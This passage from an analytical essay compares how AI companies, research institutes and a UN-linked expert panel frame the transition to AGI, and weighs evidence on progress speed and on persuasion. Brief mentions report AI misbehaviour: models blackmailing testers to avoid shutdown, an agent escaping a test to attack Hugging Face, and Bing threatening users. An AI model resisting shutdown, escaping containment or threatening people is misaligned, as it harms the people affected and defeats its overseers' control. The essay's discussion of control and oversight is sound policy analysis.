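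In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "urgent action" during the "precious window before AGI arrives", as TechRadar reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. "Window" conveys more urgency than "transition" because it puts the time for acting before AGI arrives. By October he was warning that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and that rules should wait until people understand the technology better. The Free Press Journal finds this hard to reconcile with a report that, a week earlier in Dublin, he had predicted a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The statements need not conflict, since companies can raise standards without a law. But if AGI is two or three years away, waiting to understand the technology could take up most of the time left to act.

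Of the four companies, Meta comes closest to plain reassurance. In August 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words (CBS News, *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, 2026). He predicts that people will be using superintelligence "in the next few years" to invent things, start businesses and improve their health. He is surprised that so many AI developers talk in a way "filled with doom". He also can't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it, a question Amodei answers by saying that somebody else will build it anyway.

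Zuckerberg bases his optimism mainly on history. He argues that people feared each transformative technology, and that each time more of them ended up sharing in prosperity, health and freedom. This is a reasonable argument about the eventual outcomes, but it gives little evidence of what the transitions were like for those who lived through them. The earlier technologies also could not invent anything themselves, and he thinks the challenges of superintelligence will probably exceed any in our lifetimes.

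Zuckerberg worries most about concentrated power, so he wants individuals to steer the transition, each with a powerful AI system of their own. He also thinks each company should set its own pace. In September 2026 he rejected an industry-wide slowdown in a post that Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety* quotes at length. He argued that companies already have reason to make their models safe, because nobody will want an agent that doesn't do what they ask and a company whose model causes harm faces liability. Meta had held back its model Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking other companies to do the same.

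The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes slow down without an agreement. It doesn't show whether a company would accept a delay that made it lose its place among the leaders, which is the case people want an agreement for. Liability is also limited, because no company can pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters ordinary harm better than it deters a catastrophe.

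In the same post, Zuckerberg committed "the significant majority" of Meta's computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". Of all his statements, this one bears most directly on the speed of takeoff. But it doesn't cap the amount of computing power left for other uses. If Meta doubled its computing power and gave users 70% of it throughout, the remaining 30% would double too.

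### Forethought, MIRI and ControlAI

Forethought uses the verb "navigate", which implies that someone is steering towards a destination, in this case a world with superintelligent systems. The institute thinks some of what seems like science fiction may become reality this decade, including miracle drugs but also new bioweapons, automated militaries and superhuman persuasion. Its researchers want to know how to control powerful systems, how to share the wealth those systems create and what rights to give digital minds. They also pay attention to "reaching really good futures", a larger aim than avoiding catastrophe.

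Forethought doesn't say in its mission statement who should manage the transition or whether people ought to build superintelligence. It shares its results with think tanks, companies, policymakers and the public. A research institute can study the transition without endorsing it, and may reasonably leave the question of whether to build superintelligence to others, but a reader could easily take the phrase "how to navigate" to mean that the decision to build it has already been made.

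MIRI, which took its present name in 2013, has held three very different positions on advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than people. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to alignment. It worked on making superintelligence safe for well over a decade afterwards, including several years on the mathematics that alignment might require.

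In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more concerned that AI smarter than people might arrive relatively soon. By 2020 they had become pessimistic about whether alignment research, their own or anyone else's, would succeed in time. After the success of ChatGPT they turned to warning the public, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All of this comes from MIRI's own account of its history, written after its latest change of course, though in it MIRI admits that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

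MIRI's case for a halt therefore depends on whether superintelligence would arrive before researchers solve the alignment problem. The case is weaker if superintelligence is much further off than MIRI thinks, or alignment much easier. MIRI doesn't rule out superintelligence forever, since the halt would end once researchers had solved alignment. Its staff have drafted an international agreement against the "premature" creation of superintelligence and begun research on what they call an "Off Switch". Both are attempts to supply the enforcement that Amodei thinks is missing. But a draft is far from an agreement signed by the United States and China, so he could still be right about the politics.

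ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns in Britain and the United States, warns that a successful attempt to build superintelligence would risk human extinction. It adds that "humanity can choose a different future" and that "there is a narrow path through". Although ControlAI opposes building superintelligence, it too uses the image of a passage, but one that avoids superintelligence.

ControlAI has drafted bills for both countries and won support from high-ranking politicians. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) reproduces its petition, in which ControlAI distinguishes specialised AI, which "boosts growth, innovation, and public services", from superintelligent systems, which would endanger national and global security. ControlAI asks the British government for binding regulation of only the most powerful systems, a narrower demand than MIRI's call for a halt. Suleyman draws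 a similar line between specialised and general systems, but he concluded that Microsoft needed a superintelligence team.

### The panel that was not quite the UN's

Nine experts convened by a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly produced *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Some news coverage credited the UN as a whole. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* reported that "The United Nations has issued a warning", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* also attributed the document to the organisation.

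The council dates from 1992 and meets once a year to discuss how to support the UN and the Assembly's current president. dw2 compares it to the House of Lords. At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, it called for a panel on AGI, which presented its report in Bratislava in April 2025 and released it the following month. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the members, who included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. The report was expert advice to the General Assembly, and no government had to agree to any of it, though a headline that credits the UN suggests that governments have agreed on something.

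All nine panel members thought it possible that AGI would arrive this decade, according to the Spanish translation of their report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025). Glenn (2025) wrote in slides from June that the panel "agrees that AGI might well be developed within 5 Years". The two timeframes are nearly the same, but "might well" sounds more confident than "possible".

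The panel argues that governments should start setting up national and international governance at once, because it takes years and AGI could arrive before the end of the decade. The argument doesn't require certainty about the date. If a treaty takes five years and AGI might take five, a government that waits to be certain risks finishing the treaty too late.

The panel's tone can be discounted a little, because the council instructed the panel in its terms of reference to stress "the urgency of addressing AGI issues as soon as possible". The panel could hardly have reported that there was plenty of time, though its members may well have thought the issues were urgent anyway.

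dw2 quotes the six outcomes that the panel wanted governments to prevent:

- Effects that nobody can reverse, if AGI escapes human oversight.
- New weapons of mass destruction, including swarms of autonomous weapons.
- Cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and other critical systems.
- Extreme concentration of wealth and power, with mass unemployment and possibly war.
- Existential risk, from misuse or from systems that pursue goals of their own.
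- The loss of AGI's benefits, such as cures for cancer and an end to poverty.

The last item explains why the panel did not ask for a halt. It thought AGI was dangerous, but also that humanity would be much worse off without it. It asked for a session of the General Assembly on AGI to consider four proposals. A global observatory would track progress and give governments early warning. A certification system, Glenn writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, would check that AI systems are aligned with human values and "non-deceptive". A framework convention would sort AGI development into tiers of risk, with licensing for some and "red lines or tripwires" that developers must not cross. The UN would also study whether it needs an agency for AGI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

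Red lines would make not building an option only in part, because they would rule out certain systems and let the rest go ahead. How many they ruled out would depend entirely on where governments drew the lines, which the panel left open.

The panel also used two definitions of AGI. In the summary, AGI matches or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. In the terms of reference, it can also edit its own code and act autonomously. A year later, in slides for the same council, Glenn treated these as separate stages. Some people think that "early AGI", which fits the summary's definition, already exists. "Mid AGI", which can rewrite its own code, could arrive in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. The 2025 forecast may therefore already have come true or may have five years to run, depending on which definition is used.

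According to UN News (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in its preliminary report of July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Panel co-chair Maria Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high".

The UN's panel was not set up to study a transition to AGI, however. In a note that Glenn reproduced in May 2026, Bengio, who sits on both panels, regretted that the UN's has no working group on AGI. He wrote that most members worry more about present harms, inequality and human rights, and that both academics and members with industry ties had resisted more hypothetical subjects. He expected the panel to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. The preliminary report nevertheless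 raised the "controllability of future AI systems".

### The answers side by side

| Who | What arrives | When | How fast | Who steers | Is not building it an option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Amodei | "Powerful AI" | Perhaps 2027, very probably within a few years | Smooth growth that speeds up as AI builds AI | Companies, and democracies with limited rules | No, apart from a slight moderation |
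| Microsoft, Suleyman | Specialised "humanist" superintelligence | In medicine, within a few years | Exponential | Companies and governments together | Yes, for the unlimited kind |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | AGI with the full human range | 2028 or 2029 | No large jumps, calendar speed open | Companies and governments, as stewards | Takes its arrival for granted |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | Superintelligence as a personal tool | The next few years | At each company's own pace | Individuals, and each company for itself | Takes its arrival for granted, though a company may delay |
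| Forethought | A world with superintelligent systems | Possibly this decade | A century of progress within years | Names nobody in particular | Leaves the question open |
| MIRI | Superintelligence, with extinction as the default | Before anyone solves alignment | Too fast for alignment research | Governments, through an agreement | Yes, and necessary for now |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence beyond anyone's control | No date | No estimate | Lawmakers, through binding rules | Yes |
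| Panel for the former presidents | AGI, perhaps superintelligence later | Possibly this decade | Faster than governments can prepare | The General Assembly and its members | In part, through red lines |

Amodei, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and the panel all think something momentous may arrive within a few years, but they draw incompatible conclusions about what to do. Amodei calls for export controls, Hassabis for stewardship, Zuckerberg for personal superintelligence for everyone, and the panel for a UN convention.

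The organisations divide more clearly on whether not building advanced AI is an option. All four companies are trying to build it, and only Microsoft treats not building it as a serious possibility. The organisations that want a halt or a ban don't build AI. This could be because people who think superintelligence is avoidable don't go to work for companies that make it, or because a company finds it easier to believe that its product is inevitable. The texts don't show which explanation is right.

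### The same word for comfort and for alarm

Words such as "navigate" and "steward" are mildly reassuring whatever follows them, because they imply that somebody is in charge. Forethought and Hassabis use them this way, though both also describe serious dangers.

Other writers use "transition" as a warning. The last of Glenn's stages is a "Transition to Artificial Super Intelligence that is beyond human control", so here the word marks the point at which people lose control. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* reports that he has also described governing the transition to AGI as perhaps the hardest management problem humanity has ever faced. Amodei uses the word for a more personal change. He writes that people will have to stop basing their self-worth on the economic value they produce, which he calls "a transition society has to make" and one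 that could go badly.

The UNCPGA panel's report comes closest to promising a smooth transition when it refers to a safe and harmonious integration of AGI ("integración segura y armoniosa" in the Spanish version). But the panel wrote that guaranteeing this would take proactive international governance. Zuckerberg and Suleyman are more reassuring than anyone else here. They promise a good outcome, though neither claims that the transition will be free of upheaval.

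These organisations therefore rarely say plainly, in their own texts, that a smooth transition is coming and that others have it under control. An experiment that showed people this message would test wording that almost none of them has published.

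## Is there good reason to expect the change to be gradual and manageable?

AI's abilities have so far grown along fairly regular curves, and most of the economy adopts new technology slowly, so there is good reason to expect gradual change. These patterns are weaker evidence that the change will be manageable, because a regular curve can still be very steep and AI companies use their own systems to build the next ones. This evidence can help us judge whether a "smooth transition" message is true, but not whether it persuades people.

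### The record so far

METR's widely shared measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long people took to do it. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days across models from GPT-2 onwards.

Newer models have improved faster. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR had already suspected that time horizons had been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had only six data points. The post puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

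These doubling times seem fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the people who tried the harder tasks were also more skilled. If they were, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

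The trend is clearest for tasks that a computer can check. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that AI was still weaker at judgment than at coding. For example, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This weakens the case for gradual change a little, because a government can plan around a trend only if someone can still measure it.

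Progress in ordinary work may also be slower than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the trend predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual work.

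### Two smooth curves

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

The governor of Illinois signed the state's frontier AI law in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028, roughly 18 months later. In that time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about 6, if it doubles every seven months, and by 2^(18/4), or about 23, if it doubles every four. If a system could do a one-day task when the law was signed, its successor could do a task of six working days by the first audit on the slower trend, or 23 working days, about a month of someone's work, on the faster one.

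Small errors in the doubling time matter more when growth is fast. Over 18 months, a doubling time within 10% of four months gives 17-fold to 32-fold growth, while one within 10% of seven months gives only about fivefold to sevenfold growth. Even if METR had overstated every horizon by a factor of 2.3, systems on the four-month trend would reach the reported levels less than five months late.

A system with a horizon 23 times as long gives an auditor much more to check, even though it is not 23 times as useful or as dangerous. Someone can read the record of one day's work in an afternoon, but not the record of a month's work by a system that runs as thousands of copies.

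The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. But in November 2026, METR still found exponential growth in some abilities.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of AI research matters much less than people assume. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control.

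They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it. People and firms then have to adopt the products, and society has to change its habits, organisations and laws to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the other steps.

Safety is one such limit. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for this caution. The company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that had looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests the tool was partly repeating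 the doctor's diagnosis.

Habits and organisations also limit the speed of change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

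Some knowledge also takes time to acquire. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but developing them took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing. Testing drugs and economic policies is slow for a similar reason, since it means experimenting on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI system without being cleverer than it, by limiting what it has the power to do. Developers can audit and monitor it, give it access only to what it needs, and build in circuit breakers like those regulators added to stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competition to help. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But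 a regulator helped by taking Cruise's licence away. Nobody can do that to an army, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects will be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this. METR's curve therefore can't refute their conclusion, though evidence about how people use AI could.

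Scott Alexander accepts that diffusion is hard but expects it to be quicker this time. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, so he guesses it will take ten years, or fewer if AI can help firms adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people confuse access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. That figure is from 2025, and use has probably grown since.

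Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for hospitals, factories and law firms, but it has two gaps. The first is that some harms don't require many people to adopt AI, because one group with a new weapon is enough. They write that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not when they develop it, but the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of a test. The second gap is that AI companies use AI themselves. They already have the data, the staff and the motive, and they don't need to rebuild a factory or wait for a regulator before they use a new model to help build the next.

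### AI that speeds up AI research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), written for Forethought, also starts from the slowness of institutions but concludes that the world is in danger of being overwhelmed. Its argument depends on the combined research effort of people and machines. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper estimates that the total cognitive work of AI grows more than 500 times as fast.

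Several trends drive this growth. Developers have increased the computing power used for leading models about 4.5-fold a year, though the estimate for recent years ranges from 1.5-fold to nearly 12-fold. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and refinements after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these amount to more than a 30-fold improvement each year.

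An example with invented numbers shows why this could take people by surprise. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work this year and AI does one. Human work grows by 4% a year and AI's grows 25-fold a year. The total is 101 units this year, 129 next year and 733 the year after. Research effort rises by 28% in the first year and almost sixfold in the second, although neither growth rate has changed.

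Discoveries don't increase in proportion to research effort, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. They still think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

One thought experiment imagines the technology of the last hundred years arriving in the ten years after 1925. In it, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, history would only run faster, but people would think no faster than before. It would be as if technology had kept its real pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes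 a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions will delay the effects of AI, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think they will respond to those effects too late. Each view seems right about some technologies. Slow institutions delay the benefits of a new drug, which needs trials, factories and doctors before it can help anyone. But a new weapon needs much less before it can do harm, so slow institutions mostly delay the defence against it.

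*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, gives dates for this kind of acceleration. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon produces superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their follow-up that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They added that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it does happen.

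METR tested part of this in 2026 by spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the cause. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this speed-up is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

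This is the best available evidence that the feedback has begun, but it has serious weaknesses. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be modest, and METR could measure it only on easily measured tasks. If AI remains poor at judgment, human researchers may become the bottleneck. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence behind the 80% figure and the analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

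Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one step up. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included, so a regulator who relied on public information could have missed it.

### Failures that give no usable warning

OpenAI's case for releasing systems step by step depends on developers learning from each failure before a larger one happens. In 2023 Altman showed a draft of the company's plan to a critic, who later published their comments on it. The critic doubted that experience with weak systems would help much with problems that developers get only one chance to solve. They also expected sudden changes that no release schedule could make gradual. By the critic's account, Altman adjusted some of the wording but didn't engage much with the disagreement.

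A weak system may behave well only because it has no opportunity to do serious harm, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence about a stronger system that has the opportunity. Even without that problem, a system that completes 10,000 tasks without a disaster could still have a true disaster rate of about 3 in 10,000, since at that rate a clean record would occur about 5% of the time. Over ten million tasks, the same rate would produce about 3,000 disasters. The calculation also assumes that later tasks and systems resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each system is more capable than the last.

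Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the critic for many cases. Engineers don't have to foresee every failure if they can keep each one small by limiting what a system can access and making its actions reversible. This should work wherever the limits hold, but it is less reassuring for a system capable enough to get around them, which is the case the critic had in mind.

A warning can also be clear and still change little. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023, and most people laughed it off.

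### Does early release buy time?

Releasing AI systems early gives people experience with them, but it may also hasten the more advanced systems that people need that experience to handle. Scott Alexander raised this objection to OpenAI's 2023 plan in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten). He wrote that a company that wanted a gradual transition would release one system, then wait for society to adapt and researchers to learn what they could before releasing another. OpenAI, however, released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

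Alexander used forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, to illustrate how much research time early releases might have taken away. Its forecast for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, leaving alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought this shift was probably an overreaction. But if early releases really had taken away twelve years, a year of research with the new systems would have to be worth two and a half years without them to justify the releases. One researcher told him that speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

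Alexander also considered three reasons why a careful company might hurry now in order to have more time later:

- **It could build a lead.** If the most careful company is ahead, it can slow down just before AI becomes dangerous, when the systems available for study are most informative.
- **It could use up the easy improvements.** Progress would then depend on building more computers, which is slow and hard to hide. This would leave more time between AI that is slightly smarter than people and AI that is vastly smarter.
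- **It could bring on an early scare.** A frightening but limited incident might lead governments to act while there was still time.

The first depends on keeping the lead, which OpenAI had not done. According to Alexander, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Anthropic's findings now count against the second, because the company could hardly have doubled its pace without relying on extra computing power if software improvements had run out. The third requires governments to respond sensibly, and Alexander doubted that they would.

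The best defence of OpenAI's early releases is that competitors would have come anyway, as they did when it held back the full GPT-2. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and it's hard to believe that investors and rivals took no notice. The size of the effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. Early release has clearly provided experience, but there is little sign that it has given people more time to adapt, and it may well have left them less.

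### Adaptation and backlash

In his 2025 essay on a gentle singularity, Altman relied on people's ability to adapt to almost anything. One critic replied that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or to competitors that are better at everything. The critic gave the example of chess, where a person working with a computer could for a while beat a computer alone, but eventually the person added nothing.

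Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that chess is a misleading guide, because it rewards fast calculation and most work doesn't. They also expect AI to make people more capable, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. This answer is reasonable for jobs that depend on knowing an organisation or dealing with its customers, but weaker for jobs that consist mostly of tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI is improving fastest.

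The political reaction to AI may not be gradual, even if the technology is. Job losses can build up slowly for years and then decide an election. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI could be unlike earlier automation because it replaces cognitive work, spreads worldwide, has uses almost everywhere and matters to national security. The people who lose out may therefore include many who know how to lobby, sue and write for newspapers, which could make the reaction sudden.

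Public anger is one way democracies slow down a technology people don't want, so a backlash isn't necessarily a failure of the transition. But angry voters tend to act against what they can see. They might block a useful diagnostic tool in their local hospital but not the research AI companies do in private.

### Which of the four claims the evidence supports

The phrase "a smooth transition" combines four claims, and the evidence from 2026 best supports the claim that progress has no jumps. METR's measurements have followed a fairly regular curve for years, and even at Anthropic, METR found a steeper slope rather than a jump. The evidence is weaker for judgment and open-ended work, which METR has only begun to measure.

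Progress is probably slow enough to follow in most workplaces. It may be too fast to follow in AI research, since METR needed 11 weeks of private access to find an acceleration that was barely visible in the public models.

The claim that institutions can manage the change has much less support. Electricity and self-driving cars show only that institutions can manage a technology that takes decades to arrive, whereas AI's time horizon may grow 23-fold between the signing of a law and the first audit under it.

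The trends don't show that advanced AI is inevitable. They cover a period when companies spent more every year on building it, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if those companies stopped or governments made them stop.

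## Is the language of transition a forecast, a plan or persuasion?

Companies spend more on AI every year partly because so many people say that advanced AI is coming. Predicting the transition can therefore help to bring it about. Most statements about the transition are both forecasts and persuasion. Few are plans, because a plan has to specify an outcome, and the word "transition" leaves open who will be in charge at the end.

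Texts and interviews can show what a speaker stood to gain from a message about a smooth transition, but not how the message affected its audience.

### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

Sociologists call the study of such effects the sociology of expectations, a field that gave its name to *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown and colleagues. Its central idea is that statements about a technology's future attract money, allies and rules, which then help to bring that future about. The process runs roughly like this:

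1. Somebody credible describes a future in which a technology does something valuable.
2. Investors and researchers commit themselves before the technology exists, because anyone who waits for proof will arrive late.
3. Other people take those commitments as a sign that insiders know something, and join in.
4. Governments offer subsidies and write rules for the technology they expect. By now the promise has become something like a duty, and a company that doesn't pursue it has to explain why.
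5. With more money and staff the technology improves, which seems to confirm the original description.

The language of transition can persuade people without anyone lying. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most when a product has yet to prove its usefulness but still needs investment. That describes superintelligence well, but not chatbots, which already have paying customers.

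Altman himself gave an example in his essay on a gentle singularity. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, summarises it in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. People fund data centres because they expect AI to create value, the data centres make stronger AI possible, and stronger AI creates more value. The first investments depend on expected value because nobody has yet earned the revenue that would justify them.

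Suppose a data centre needs ten investors, and each will join only if she expects the other nine to. If they all believe a forecast that the project will go ahead, they invest and it does, but if they all believe a forecast that it will fail, nobody invests and it fails. Either forecast comes true if the investors believe it, so its accuracy is very weak evidence of how well the forecaster understood AI.

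In mid-2025 Pethokoukis could find only two real-world signs that advanced AI was close: what chief executives said and how much money was flowing in. If the money flowed partly because of what the chief executives said, the two signs weren't independent evidence. METR's measurements are better evidence, because investors' confidence can't by itself make a model complete a longer task.

In a more recent case, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its November 2026 public share sale that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. A week after the shares began trading, Amodei wrote that AI building AI might need limits because it could improve faster than people can control. The acceleration gives investors a reason to buy and regulators a reason to intervene.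 Both statements may well be accurate, but only the first helps Anthropic raise money for its next model.

### The manufacture of inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks companies use such expectations to gain power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, he describes "the manufacture of inevitability", in which executives say that AGI is coming whether we like it or not, when it is actually the result of decisions about what to fund. He argues that people who accept this stop asking whether anyone should build AGI and ask only who should manage its arrival. The obvious candidates are the people building it, because they understand it best. O'Sullivan calls them "reluctant guardians" and says this role requires a great deal of capital and very little regulation.

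He finds the assumption in ordinary vocabulary too. To call alignment the central problem, for example, is to assume that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Competition then helps make the prediction come true. Each company says that if it slows down, a less careful rival will build superhuman AI first, so "speed becomes safety". Meanwhile, researchers who might have worked on other kinds of AI go to the large laboratories, where the money is, and fewer alternatives get developed.

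If four companies are racing, each can correctly say that the other three would carry on without it. But all four could stop together, so the argument about rivals depends on whether anyone could enforce an agreement to stop. Amodei's case against a halt depends on this too.

O'Sullivan is less convincing on some other points. He thinks the predicted arrival of AGI always stays five to twenty years away, near enough to justify investment and far enough away to postpone accountability. That was a fair description for decades, but Hassabis has since brought his date forward to 2028 or 2029, so his prediction can soon be checked. The long record of failed promises also counts against O'Sullivan's larger claim. If expectations were enough to produce a technology, human-level AI would have arrived long ago. Expectations can attract funding for an attempt, but they don't guarantee that it will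 succeed.

His argument about regulation is also awkward. He says that talk of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation, but he complains that it led the United States to impose its most forceful duties on developers of the largest models, in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Those duties fell on the companies he thinks the talk protects. He is more convincing when he says this talk draws attention away from people AI harms now, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

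He also goes too far in writing that the fundamental question is who benefits from the belief that AGI is coming. A legislature still needs to know whether AGI is coming, because a prediction can be true even if someone profits from it.

Pethokoukis, from the opposite side of politics, reads the essay in a similar way. He calls his readers "Up Wingers", a label for technological optimists. Thomas's *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* traces their outlook to early transhumanism. Pethokoukis is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle transition, but he thinks Altman wrote the essay to "inform and also persuade". In his view, Altman responded to Amodei's warnings about jobs and to polls showing a wary public by presenting superintelligence as inevitable but incremental. "Make the future feel inevitable rather than threatening, and resistance dissolves", Pethokoukis writes.

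In that last sentence, he comes closer than anyone else here to saying what the "smooth transition" message does to people, but he offers no evidence. The opposite effect is just as easy to imagine, since people who hear that something is coming whether they like it or not may get angry. One reader commented under his post that the developers were underestimating a "boiling rage".

O'Sullivan and Pethokoukis each chose the few texts they read. A more systematic analysis would fix the sample in advance, remove the names, and have several people judge independently whether each text presents the arrival of advanced AI as certain. Without such safeguards, a critic can find almost any tone in the output of companies that publish this much. Their rivals also sometimes question that certainty. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's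 chief AI officer, asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. However, the sentence "Superintelligence is arriving" appeared in the same post.

### Companies that warn

Several of these companies frighten people, which is the obvious reply to the charge that they reassure the public. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Tao Lin, who works on the company's safeguards, told an interviewer that nearly every human will become permanently unemployable, and added that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the interview spread widely, and it would make a poor advertisement. Anthropic has also published unflattering test results, including some in which its models resorted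 to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

So the simple version of the charge, that companies use transition language to keep everyone calm, is wrong about at least one of the most important companies. Critics reply that warnings can be profitable too, and they have suggested at least three ways, some of which hold up better than others.

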